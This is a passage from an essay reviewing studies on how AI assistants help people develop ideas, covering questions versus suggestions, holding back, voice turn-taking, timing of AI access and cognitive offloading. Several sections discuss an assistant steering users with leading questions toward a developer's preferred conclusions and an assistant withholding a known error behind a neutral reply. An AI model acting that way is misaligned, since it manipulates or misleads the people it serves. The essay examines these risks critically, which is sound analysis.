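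Ideas from the question group were much more diverse than the model-led ones (d = 0.76), but ideas from the plain chatbot group were equally diverse. The researchers suspect that some plain chatbot users strayed from the task, which would have made their ideas look more varied. One proposed gathering friends to listen to audiobooks in a parked car, which is already an ordinary use of a car stereo.

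Questions led to more felt ownership than either the rewrites (d = 0.57) or the plain chatbot (d = 0.60). People who worked alone scored higher still, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so it would be more accurate to call questions the least damaging of the four kinds of AI help than to say, as the researchers do, that they preserve ownership.

Questions also took the most effort. The question group's workload score was 10 points above the plain chatbot group's and 19 above the model-led group's. Their score was roughly the same as that of people who had no help. Suggestions took almost as much effort but achieved less, so effort alone doesn't explain the better ideas.

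The difference may come from how people used the effort. Two raters examined 20 conversations from each AI condition. In the model-led condition, 18 of 20 people accepted the rewrite without adding anything. In the suggestion condition, 16 added nothing or only minor details, which had mostly come from the model. In the question condition, all 20 added substantial detail of their own, and eight also combined or restructured parts of the idea into something new.

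### What the question condition contained

These results are often going to be summarized as "questions work", but the model in the question condition did more than ask. According to the prompts that the researchers published, it first gave a fact about a car feature and asked how that could inspire a new version of the idea. It then gave an analogy from another field and asked the same thing. (Their description of the method has the model writing the alternative ideas itself, whereas the prompts leave that to the user. Under either description, the model supplied content.)

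One participant wanted to use car cameras for video calls. The model pointed out that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, and the participant changed the idea to detecting threats and improving personal security. The participant made the connection, but might never have made it without that fact. The model combined an eliciting question with a fact, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

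People in the question, suggestion and model-led conditions had to write an idea before the model replied, whereas people with the plain chatbot could ask it for one straight away. Writing an idea first, rather than the questions, may therefore explain some of the increase in felt ownership compared with the plain chatbot.

The researchers emphasize a further analysis, which tracked how each person's idea changed between its first and final versions. Diversity scores rose by 0.07 with questions and fell by 0.09 with rewrites and 0.03 with suggestions. But this analysis compared the final ideas with the average of the group's starting ideas, so a rise means that people moved away from where the group began, not necessarily that they moved apart from one another. The model-led group also started out far more spread out than the question group (about 0.50 compared with 0.37), perhaps because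 of the ten-word limit, so its score had more room to fall.

### A second task, with different results

In the second experiment, researchers asked 640 people to think of a physical product that UK university students would buy for less than £40. Another 320 students rated the ideas. This time every condition had the same 15-word limit on the first idea. The researchers also added a model-led condition with several rounds, in which people chose from alternatives that the model had written.

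The table compares the two experiments using effect sizes from Feuerriegel's team. A positive number means the condition named first did better. "Rewrite" is the model-led condition in which the model rewrote the idea once.

| Comparison | Cars (d) | Student products (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: questions vs no AI | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Quality: rewrite vs no AI | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Quality: suggestions vs no AI | 0.13 | 0.04 |
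| Diversity: questions vs rewrite | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Diversity: suggestions vs rewrite | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| Diversity: questions vs plain chatbot | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| Felt ownership: questions vs plain chatbot | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Felt ownership: suggestions vs plain chatbot | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The findings on quality held up well. Questions and rewrites improved quality by almost the same amount, and suggestions again did not improve it. Questions also still led to a stronger feeling of ownership than the plain chatbot and both model-led versions, although the main and backup analyses gave different results for which model-led version lowered ownership more. Workload followed the same order as before, at 57.1 for questions, 52.4 for suggestions, and 46.0 and 44.0 for the two model-led versions.

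But the question group's ideas were clearly less diverse than the plain chatbot group's. This is easy to miss because the researchers had planned to test only whether questions would do better, so their results list the comparison as an unsupported hypothesis. Suggestions, which had seemed to narrow people's ideas about cars, now produced a more diverse pool than questions did. The researchers propose that inventing a product makes people look for a real need, so they treat suggestions as inspiration instead of copying them. That could be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

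Some of the change may also come from the model's instructions. In the product experiment, the model in the question condition had to be critical and tell users plainly if an idea was hard to understand or didn't seem feasible, so people in this condition got an assessment of their ideas as well as questions.

Better-rated ideas weren't always more attractive to buyers either. Student raters said they were no more likely to buy products from the single-rewrite condition (2.24 on a seven-point scale) than products from people working alone (2.34). Products from the question condition scored 2.51. These differences are small, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

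The two experiments are good evidence that when an assistant asks questions and adds some relevant knowledge, people can produce ideas about as good as the assistant's own rewrites and feel that the ideas are more their own. The experiments don't show that questions generally make a pool of ideas more diverse. Every participant also had a definite assignment, whereas the librarian is still working out what the problem is.

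### Questions with and without knowledge

Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni came closer to testing questions alone in *Thinking Assistants* (2023). They asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One of four groups wrote their thoughts in an empty text box. Each of the other three talked to a different chatbot, which only asked questions, only gave advice, or did both.

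When one participant wondered how to decide, the question-only version would reply, "What values are most important to you in your life right now?" The combined version first offered a few considerations, such as what the person would be willing to compromise on in the short term, and then asked, "What aspects of your life are non-negotiable for you?"

Two raters counted the reasons and strategies in each conversation or diary entry without knowing which version the person had used. The combined version produced significantly more than any of the others. Questions alone did not do detectably better than the empty text box, but each group had only about 20 people. Some people in the question-only group found the questions hard to answer and felt that the conversation wasn't making progress.

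The combined version's lead may be smaller than it looks. Raters counted the strategies people discussed in the conversation, some of which the chatbot may have introduced. People's own ratings of how deeply they had thought did not differ between groups. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that separates asking from informing, and it does not support asking alone.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, used questions that carried even more information. In it, 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. They received no feedback, an explanation from an AI system, or the relevant information phrased as a question. The questions helped people spot flawed statements better than the explanations did. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* later turned the technique into design guidance,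 with a warning that measures against relying too much on AI can backfire and need testing with real users.

The finding is historically important, but it applies less well to the librarian, because an assistant doesn't know in advance why the reading room is empty. In the study, the AI system explaining the statements was always correct, so its questions worked like a teacher's, pointing people towards a real error.

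How useful a question is also depends on what the person already knows. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a tool that displayed questions next to its predictions about treatments for back pain. One question asked whether it was relevant that the patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50. The specialists mostly didn't find the questions helpful, because they either considered the points routinely or thought they didn't matter much. They saw some value in the questions as end-of-day reminders and as help for less experienced colleagues.

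The researchers concluded from the interviews that a question should fit the context and raise something outside the person's usual reasoning. The person should be able to answer it and act on the answer. It should also come at a good moment and not demand too much.

By those standards, "What have you noticed on weekday mornings?" is a good question for the librarian, who has watched the room for months, while the assistant has never seen it. "How could you attract retired people?" is a worse question if the librarian has never run an event, because they would be searching for an answer they don't have, like Park's question-only group.

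### Evidence from drafting, surveys and personal writing

Asking questions has also worked fairly well in other kinds of conversation, though studies measure this in very different ways. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), an assistant asked users three questions before drafting a letter, email or short report. Users then compared two drafts without knowing which one used their answers. They preferred the draft based on their answers in 41 of 71 cases and the other in 25. In the 36 cases where users went on to refine the drafts, that preference shrank to 18 against 13, which was not statistically significant. The questions may have helped users get a good draft sooner without improving the final one.

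About three quarters of the people in this study agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways, and 59% disagreed that answering them was annoying. But users abandoned 14 of the original 89 requests partway through, so the most annoyed people may not have reached the survey. Users valued questions that made them think more than questions that only gathered facts. In an earlier pilot, the assistant asked for details such as the user's name, which people could easily have filled in themselves.

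*From Prompts to Probes* reports a survey experiment with 151 people. Participants gave longer answers that covered more themes when a chatbot followed up on what they had written. Survey researchers want that, but a longer answer about the reading room wouldn't necessarily be better.

*AI-mediated instructional guidance* (Degen, 2026) covers a case more like the librarian's, because people often start on a research question without knowing quite what they want to find out. In it, 65 students wrote a research question and then refined it with a chatbot. Some used an ordinary chatbot that could suggest wording and give direct answers, and others used a Socratic one that asked them to clarify, justify and revise. Students with the Socratic chatbot reported more reflection and more independent thinking, after some initial irritation, but two raters found no detectable difference in the quality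 of the research questions. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) studied writing that people do partly for their own sake. They had 401 people spend at least 15 minutes writing either a thank-you letter or a reflection on things they were grateful for. For about half, whenever they stopped typing for 20 seconds, an assistant asked a question such as "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?" For the rest, it offered to complete their sentence after a pause of about one second.

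People who got questions gave themselves a larger share of ownership on a slider that divided it between the writer and the AI, but there was no significant difference on an ordinary ownership scale. People who got sentence completions found the system easier to use, and their positive feelings rose more. Some people overlooked the questions because they appeared in a side panel. The two versions differed in timing and placement as well as in the kind of help, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions instead of supplying text.

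Across these studies, questions tend to make people feel more reflective or more responsible for the result, but they improve the quality of the work less, and sometimes not at all. The exceptions are the experiments on cars and student products, where the model also supplied facts and analogies.

### Rossi's case for asking

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi makes the broadest argument for questions in *The Maieutic Machine*. "Maieutic" comes from the Greek word for midwifery. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates compares his work to that of his mother, a midwife, because he says he helps other people bring out their own ideas.

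Rossi begins by observing that in conversations with AI assistants, people ask and the assistant answers. In a real dialogue both sides ask, and the most important moment may be when one raises a question the other had never considered. Developers judge assistants mainly by the quality of their answers, so they learn little about how the assistants affect users. As answers get better, people have more reason to delegate their reflection and judgment as well as their typing.

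Rossi argues that approving a machine's recommendation isn't enough to prevent this, because agency also involves examining your assumptions, weighing alternatives and changing your mind for good reasons. An assistant could strengthen those capacities by asking which values are in conflict, whose perspective is missing, or what evidence would change the user's mind. Its success would then depend on whether the user became a better thinker.

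This is a persuasive account of what an assistant should aim for, and an educated guess about how to achieve it. Degen's students reported more reflection when a chatbot questioned them, but feeling that they had reflected doesn't mean they became better thinkers. None of the experiments described here followed people long enough to find out whether they did.

The midwife comparison also assumes that the person already has an idea to deliver, but in the most famous demonstration of the method, Socrates supplies the key idea himself. In Plato's *Meno*, he tries to show that an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry can work out how to double the area of a square if asked the right questions. After the boy guesses wrongly twice and gets stuck, Socrates draws the diagonal and asks about it. The boy then follows the reasoning, agrees to each step and reaches the answer.

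### The cost in effort

People often come to an assistant to do less work, and the workload scores show that questions give them more. Outside the laboratory, they can close the window. Park and colleagues also built Gradschool.chat, an assistant that helps people choose research directions, and studied 223 conversations with it. Most users treated it as a source of answers, and those who kept doing so were about half as engaged as those who went along with its questions. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors often had to step in because the assistant kept asking Socratic questions after a student had lost patience.

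One reply is that someone thinking out loud wants to put in the effort of developing a thought. And 60 out of 100 is hardly more than the 57.4 people reported when they worked alone. People in the car experiment's question group also seemed to enjoy using the chatbot slightly more than the other AI groups did, though the researchers report this only as a descriptive difference.

This reply works better for a librarian who has set aside half an hour to think than for one who typed two fragments between shelving and a meeting. Effort also doesn't reliably create a sense of ownership. In the car experiment, people who reported more effort felt slightly more ownership, but workload accounted for only 3% of the variation.

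An assistant can at least make its questions less of a burden. In the car experiment, the model had instructions to stay under 40 words and, while prompting people for alternatives, to ask one question per message. An assistant could also stop asking when it gets a short or irritated answer. When the librarian answers "Not sure, it's just quiet," they have nothing more to say about the noise for now, and rephrasing the question would only be tiresome.

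### When a question withholds an answer

Some people are stuck because they don't know something. If the librarian asks whether other libraries have filled their mornings, replying "What do you think they might have tried?" evades the question. Rossi accepts that people sometimes need information, direct advice or a clear answer, and that a machine that answered every practical request with a question would quickly become frustrating.

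The usual answer to this objection is to combine questions with answers, as the more successful assistants did. Park and colleagues recommend asking first and giving advice only once the assistant understands what the person needs. Their experiment doesn't show that this order is better, since the combined chatbot gave advice and asked questions in the same message. In the car experiment, the fact came before the question. None of these studies compared asking first with answering first.

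Adding information to a question brings back some of the risks of supplying ideas, because the more a fact resembles a diagnosis, the less thinking it leaves to the user. An assistant might tell the librarian, "Hard floors and bare walls make a room echo. Does that fit what you've noticed?" This could be exactly what the librarian needed, but it also makes noise the leading explanation, and specifically the kind of noise that carpets would fix.

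### Steering by question

Rossi also raises the most troubling objection, that questions can steer people. Whoever chooses which assumption to challenge, and when to stop, influences where the conversation ends up, and people may not notice because questions look less directive than statements. An assistant could lead users towards conclusions that suit its developer while appearing to help them think for themselves. One reader of the essay suspected Socrates of steering people this way, commenting that questioning "can drive a hard agenda of its own".

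A question can steer someone even when there is no bad intention behind it. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions about patients, a small number mentioned variables, such as haemoglobin levels, that weren't in the data. A doctor might reject a false statement about haemoglobin but assume from a question about it that the figure is in the records.

Answers also steer people, usually more strongly than questions do. In *Thinkink* (2026), a design study of a tool for working on ideas with a digital pen, participants worried that a model's output could bias or narrow their thinking, and some wanted questions for that reason. Rossi's safeguards are to offer more than one way of framing an issue, be open about uncertainty, and leave the user free to disagree or stop.

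Those safeguards help with the choice of topic, which no assistant can avoid making. An assistant that asks "You mentioned retired people and the noise. Is either of those worth following up, or is it something else?" still sets an agenda, but the librarian can see it and reject it. Leading questions need a different remedy. If the assistant thinks a coffee hour would work, it should say so and explain why, so that the librarian can argue with the suggestion and will know later where it came from.

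## Holding back and letting the user go first

Suggestions and questions both influence what the librarian thinks about next. An assistant that holds back leaves that to the librarian for the moment. But there are several ways to respond without adding anything new, and some of them still steer or mislead the librarian.

### Silence, acknowledgement, restatement and withholding

A voice assistant can stay silent, but the closest a text assistant can normally come is a very short reply.

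A brief acknowledgement such as "Go on" shows the librarian that the message arrived and that they can say more. It has to be neutral to work, so "Great!" doesn't, because it judges what the librarian said.

A restatement says the user's thought back to them. Withholding means not telling the user something they would want to know now, and it can look like any of the other three. If the librarian is planning around a bus that no longer runs and the assistant knows it, replying "Go on" withholds that fact, even though it sounds neutral.

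An assistant can steer the user by what it chooses to restate. The librarian made two guesses, retired people and the noise. "So you'd like to bring in retired people" drops the noise and turns a guess into a goal. "So the noise is keeping retired people away" keeps both but joins them into a theory the librarian never proposed. "Retired people, maybe, or the noise" is better because it keeps the guesses separate and tentative. This is harder after ten minutes of musing, when any restatement short enough to be useful must leave out most of what the user said, and the user may take whatever remains as the main point. The assistant can reduce this risk by using the user's own words, keeping each "maybe", and including the loose ends.

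Repeating what someone says, even exactly, can do harm. *Wait Time* (Rowe, 1986), a review of nearly 20 years of research on pauses in classrooms, warns teachers against repeating what pupils say, because pupils then say less and reason less well. After one teacher dropped the habit, a pupil explained to a classmate that they used to be able to tell from her tone which answers she liked, and could then stop thinking.

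Experiments on active listening, in which the listener shows attention and paraphrases what the speaker said, give more support to restatement. In a 2014 experiment by Harry Weger and colleagues, people talked to a trained partner who responded with paraphrases, advice or simple acknowledgements. Those who heard paraphrases felt the most understood, though paraphrases and advice both left people more satisfied than acknowledgements did. Janet Bavelas and colleagues (2000) had people describe a close call to a listener. When the listener was secretly counting words that began with "t", the speakers told their stories less well, especially the endings. An attentive listener apparently helps people to talk, but neither study measured whether one helps them work out a problem.

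### Waiting for a turn

Some of the best evidence for holding back comes from research on group brainstorming. In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularized the method, claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing real groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working separately, counting duplicates only once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four.

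Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. People in groups might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking). Making people individually accountable raised output but did not close the gap. When the researchers manipulated blocking directly, it accounted for most of the loss. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, also names blocking as the major cause.

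Groups tend to run out of ideas well before the session ends, so a lack of speaking time is unlikely to be the reason. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people waiting to speak forget an idea or decide it is no longer worth mentioning, and that listening to others interferes with their own thinking.

A long reply from an assistant could have the same effect, because the librarian has to read it before returning to their own unfinished thought. But the four experiments that found no loss all used groups of two, like a user and an assistant, so the loss in a chat is probably much smaller than in a committee.

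Badly timed interruptions may be worse than long replies. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while they watched replays of themselves writing an opinion piece with an AI tool. The tool suggested a continuation whenever they stopped typing for a second or two, often while they were working out what to say. One writer recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. Others welcomed the help, and most felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything, even when they ended up writing about topics they hadn't planned to raise. The researchers had given the tool strong opinions, so an ordinary assistant might shift people's views less, but it would interrupt them just as much.

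Rowe found that teachers typically waited a second or less after asking a question, and less than a second after a pupil stopped talking before reacting or asking something else. When teachers extended both pauses to three seconds, pupils' answers became 300% to 700% longer. Pupils also speculated more, supported more of their inferences with evidence, and asked more questions. Lengthening the pauses made little difference until they reached about 2.7 seconds.

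The pause after the pupil's answer did the most to get pupils to elaborate. It is also the pause that matters for the librarian, whose first sentence may be only the start of a thought. In one of the studies Rowe cites, independent judges gave higher ratings to answers that followed longer pauses. But some of the gain may have come from easing the competition to speak among thirty pupils, which a user alone with an assistant doesn't face.

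### How a voice assistant decides that someone has finished

A typed message ends when the user presses "send". As *FireRedChat* (2025) points out, speech has no such signal, so a voice assistant has to infer when the user has finished.

In the simplest method, software detects whether someone is speaking (voice activity detection), and the assistant replies once the silence has lasted for a set time. *TamilEOT* (2026) notes that a short wait makes the assistant talk over people who pause mid-sentence, while a long one delays every reply.

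Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, studied six recorded video calls in Turkish. They identified 578 points where a speaker's turn ended and 633 pauses after which the same person carried on. Half of the pauses lasted 0.5 seconds or less, but some were much longer. An assistant with a fixed timer would have to wait 1.38 seconds before every reply to interrupt no more than 10% of these pauses.

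An assistant can't tell from the words alone whether a user has finished, because people often pause after a complete clause. A librarian who says "The reading room is empty on weekday mornings" has finished a sentence, but may need four seconds to get to "Maybe retired people?" *Next-Turn* (2026) also points out that hesitation and planning produce silences that closely resemble real endings.

Recent systems therefore use silence as a cue to check whether the person has finished, or try to do without the timer:

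- FireRedChat runs a classifier on the transcript. Its developers trained it on about 830,000 texts, some complete and some cut off partway.
- The TamilEOT detector listens to the last few seconds of audio for prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Smart Turn v3, a widely used open model, works in a similar way.
- In *TASTE2* (2026), a tenth of a second of silence triggers a check, and the speech model that would write the reply then estimates whether the user's turn is over. If not, it stays silent.
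- Next-Turn predicts how long it will be before the person speaks again.

The gains so far can be small. Bayrak and colleagues' best text model shortened the average delay by about 0.09 seconds at the same rate of interruptions.

A more basic problem is that a classifier trained on sentences with their ends cut off learns to recognize unfinished sentences, but the librarian has completed a sentence and is still thinking. These systems are also designed to minimize delay. That makes sense for someone setting an alarm, but 1.38 seconds is only about half of the 2.7 seconds at which Rowe's effects appeared. A better detector could even make things worse for someone thinking out loud, because the assistant would reply sooner after each complete sentence. A mode in which the assistant waits to be addressed would avoid the guesswork.

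### Thinking first and using AI second

In a typed chat, holding back mainly means letting the user offer ideas first. The Digital Learning Lab's *Think First* gives a practical reason for this: people know a lot about their interests, audience and circumstances that the AI doesn't. If the AI starts by listing three plans, the librarian may never mention what they have observed in the room.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to come up with ideas supporting a claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others had to write at least three ideas of their own first. The people who started alone finished with ideas that overlapped less with the model's (d = 0.75). They also felt more in control and reported more ownership of their ideas, averaging 4.99 on a seven-point scale, compared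 with 3.97 for the other group. Their confidence in their own creativity held steady, while the other group's fell.

Some of the drop in overlap was inevitable, because the rules of the experiment had people come up with three ideas before they saw the model, so they couldn't copy those from it. The group that started alone also submitted more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), but the difference was not quite statistically significant, and nobody rated the quality of the ideas.

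*Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) did measure quality, and found a trade-off. In the study, 196 students improved a product and then invented one. For the first task, some worked alone, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to produce their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions in the first task. But everyone did the second task without AI, and the students who had thought first did better than both other groups. Those students had also received guidance on how to use ChatGPT, which may explain part of the difference.

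The time available also matters. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply. Acting as city councillors, they wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer to settle. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments drawn from the documents. The table shows the average scores.

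| Access to the model | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did clearly worse when they had to wait for the model than when they had it from the start. With 30 minutes, those who waited did better. The differences between individual 30-minute groups were not statistically significant, but the overall interaction between timing and time available was. People who had the model first then spent 20 minutes alone, but compared with the 10-minute group, they added only about 0.3 arguments that the model hadn't given them, whereas people who got the model last added 1.8. So a librarian with a free half hour has reason to think first, and one with a meeting in ten minutes should get help immediately.

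The strongest evidence against waiting comes from *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 148 teams of three people to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best, and 10 reviewing. Experts' creativity ratings averaged 4.88 for teams that had a language model during the search, 4.52 for teams that had it only during selection, and 4.39 for teams without it. The standardized difference between early and late access was 0.62. Late access was not detectably better than no AI.

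Teams with early access to AI went into selection with about 20 written ideas and then discarded most of them, while teams without AI went in with about 4. Teams with late access were supposed to be choosing, but 29% of their requests were for new options. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable improvement in quality. The model was instructed to generate ideas during the search and refine them during selection, which may explain some of the difference.

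Huang and colleagues argue that it matters whether an AI idea arrives before or after people compare their options and commit to a few. People weigh an earlier idea against the others, but they tend to accept a later one without examining it. This would reconcile their result with Qin's, because both of Qin's groups saw the model's ideas before making any selection. It also suggests that an assistant can let the librarian go first, but should offer its own ideas before the librarian picks a plan.

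That schedule is still an inference, because none of Huang's teams searched alone and then got the model in time to choose among its ideas and their own. With early access, the number of ideas the teams had drafted themselves by the end of the search also fell from 3.9 to 1.3, a drop the creativity ratings don't capture.

The case for letting people start is stronger when ideas are pooled from many users. In the metaphor experiment described earlier, ideas stayed diverse when people came up with them before the model helped. Dong and Yakura also found that the most diverse pools came from non-native English speakers who had thought of their metaphors in their first language. An assistant could invite people to think out loud in whichever language is easiest for them, even if the final proposal has to be in English.

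### When holding back is wrong

Suppose the librarian has pasted in the new bus timetable and later writes, "The number 12 gets in at nine, so retired people could come straight here." The assistant should immediately reply, "The timetable you pasted has the first number 12 arriving at 10:40," because any further planning around nine o'clock would be wasted. This corrects the error without taking over, since the librarian still decides what it means for the plan and may realize that it explains the empty room. An error that doesn't affect the plan, such as the wrong year for the library's opening, can wait. If the assistant only suspects an error, it should say that it is unsure.

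A user who is going in circles is harder to recognize. Returning to the same two options without any new detail or reason is a better sign than silence, which is a poor sign on its own, given the research on insight problems. More time to think alone may not help at that point. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people without AI wrote essays that were more one-sided when they had 30 minutes than when they had 10. Those who got the model for the last 10 of their 30 minutes made about as many arguments as people without it, but their arguments were better balanced. Eight of them had argued only against the settlement before they got the model, and they then added an average of about two points in its favour.

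With the librarian, the assistant could start by describing the loop: "You've come back to retired people three times, and each time you've stopped at who would run it." This restatement steers the librarian, but it describes a pattern they may be unable to see while talking. If that doesn't help, the assistant should offer an idea.

When someone could be hurt, the assistant shouldn't wait, because preventing harm matters far more than a few more minutes of undisturbed thought. If the librarian considers pushing a bookcase across the fire exit to reduce noise, the assistant should say that this would block an escape route. It should also speak up if a user wonders aloud about suddenly stopping a medicine. If someone hints, between remarks about the staff rota, that they don't want to be alive, just replying "Go on" would be dangerously inadequate. The assistant should ask directly whether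 they are thinking of suicide and help them reach someone who can support them.

### Delaying an idea and hiding an error

Holding back can also seem dishonest. Suppose the assistant knows that the swimming pool across town filled its quiet mornings by opening early for shift workers, but it replies "Go on" and the librarian spends twenty minutes thinking about retired people. If the librarian found out, they could reasonably feel toyed with, and feel that an adult who consults a knowledgeable source shouldn't have to work for the answer.

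An assistant that delays sharing an idea doesn't lead the librarian to believe anything false about the room, and the librarian can ask for the idea at any time. Staying quiet about an error can mislead them, because someone who explains a plan to a knowledgeable listener and hears "Go on" will reasonably assume that nothing is badly wrong so far. If the assistant knows that the bus doesn't come at nine, a neutral reply helps to keep the librarian's false belief in place, and the librarian keeps planning around it.

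This defence holds only if the assistant answers truthfully and shares its ideas when the librarian asks, "Do you have any ideas?" It can reply "I'd rather hear yours" only if the librarian has agreed to work that way. The delay also has to end, because the assistant can't tell when the librarian will close the window. An idea it meant to offer later may never arrive, which for the librarian is the same as withholding it.

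An assistant can say early on, "I have a few ideas whenever you want them." This is honest and lets the user choose when to hear them, but it could make the user try less hard. Diehl and Stroebe describe an earlier experiment in which people produced fewer ideas when they believed others in their group were working on the same object. Knowing that an assistant has ideas ready might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested it. A user who opens with "I'm thinking out loud" partly solves the problem by telling the assistant what kind of listener they want.

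Doubts about an idea's quality fall between the two cases. The assistant may suspect that a coffee hour would draw few people, but that is an opinion, and raising it while the librarian is still collecting possibilities could end a line of thought that was about to improve. The doubt can wait until the librarian begins to choose, but an assistant that still hasn't mentioned it when the librarian orders the cups is withholding it.

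## Cognitive offloading and what remains without the assistant

Most experiments on AI and ideas end when people hand in their work. A few researchers, including Wong and Qiu, continue by taking the assistant away and setting another task, to see what people can still do alone. These experiments are the main source of the worry that an assistant which supplies ideas leaves its users less able to think without it.

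### What people offload

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as physical action that changes what a person has to process for a task so that it takes less mental work. Their examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Asking an assistant for ideas also fits the definition, because typing a request saves the person from searching their own memory.

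The term covers very different activities. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* lists memory, mental arithmetic, navigation and problem solving. The librarian could offload storage by writing down how many people came in each morning, or calculation by having a spreadsheet average the counts. They could offload idea generation by asking the assistant why the room might be empty. If they then ask which explanation is most likely and accept the answer, they have also offloaded evaluation.

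Offloading often helps. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and *Offloading items from memory* cites evidence that they reliably do better when they can write things down. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, explain that a note frees the working memory that would otherwise hold its contents. With the counts on paper, the librarian can compare Tuesdays with Thursdays, which is hard to do in your head. The scientists who told Ericsson and Simon that they criticize their thoughts after writing them down were offloading storage so that they could evaluate those thoughts better.

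Grinschgl and colleagues found that offloading improved performance but weakened memory. Weaker memory hardly matters for a visitor count, because the librarian can look at the paper again. It would matter more if the librarian left the noticing to the assistant and never formed a picture of how the room is used.

*Outsourcing cognition* (2025) distinguishes offloading that supports a person's thinking, offloading that replaces it, and chronic reliance that erodes it. These categories are a useful reminder that offloading isn't necessarily harmful, but they are partly defined by their effects, so it takes experiments to find out whether asking for ideas erodes a person's thinking.

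People also offload more when it is easy. Grinschgl and colleagues describe experiments in which people relied more on their own memory when using a tool took extra time or effort. An assistant that lists three plans in reply to two fragments of thought makes offloading easier than a notebook does, because the librarian doesn't have to decide to offload.

### Taking the assistant away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems that grew from one step to three. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three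 problems alone. (The instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.)

Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and anyone could press a "skip" button. Since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions like those on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Each question gave two short texts on a topic and usually asked how the author of one would respond to the other. The AI group could use GPT-5 for the first five questions but not the last three. The table shows how people did on the last three questions in each experiment, when nobody had AI.

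| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments (d = 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42). They also skipped significantly more in the first and third, but not in the second (p = 0.24).

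The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, in order to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The experiment therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with roughly the better three quarters of the group without AI.

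Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to fix this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. This and the attention check removed about 12% of each group. The no-AI group also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the AI group lost GPT-5. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

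Even the smaller gap may not be entirely due to AI. In the second experiment, the instructions strongly encouraged the no-AI group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. Some of the people who did better without AI may have been offloading onto paper.

The results also don't show that anyone got worse at fractions during the experiment. People who mainly took answers from the AI scored 11 points lower on the test than on the three easy problems at the start, but the test was harder. The simplest explanation is that they missed some practice. The no-AI group had just worked through 11 problems, one of which came up again in the test, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers.

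Missed practice explains the extra skipping less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group described how they had used the assistant. The table compares their results on the final three problems with those of the no-AI group.

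| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
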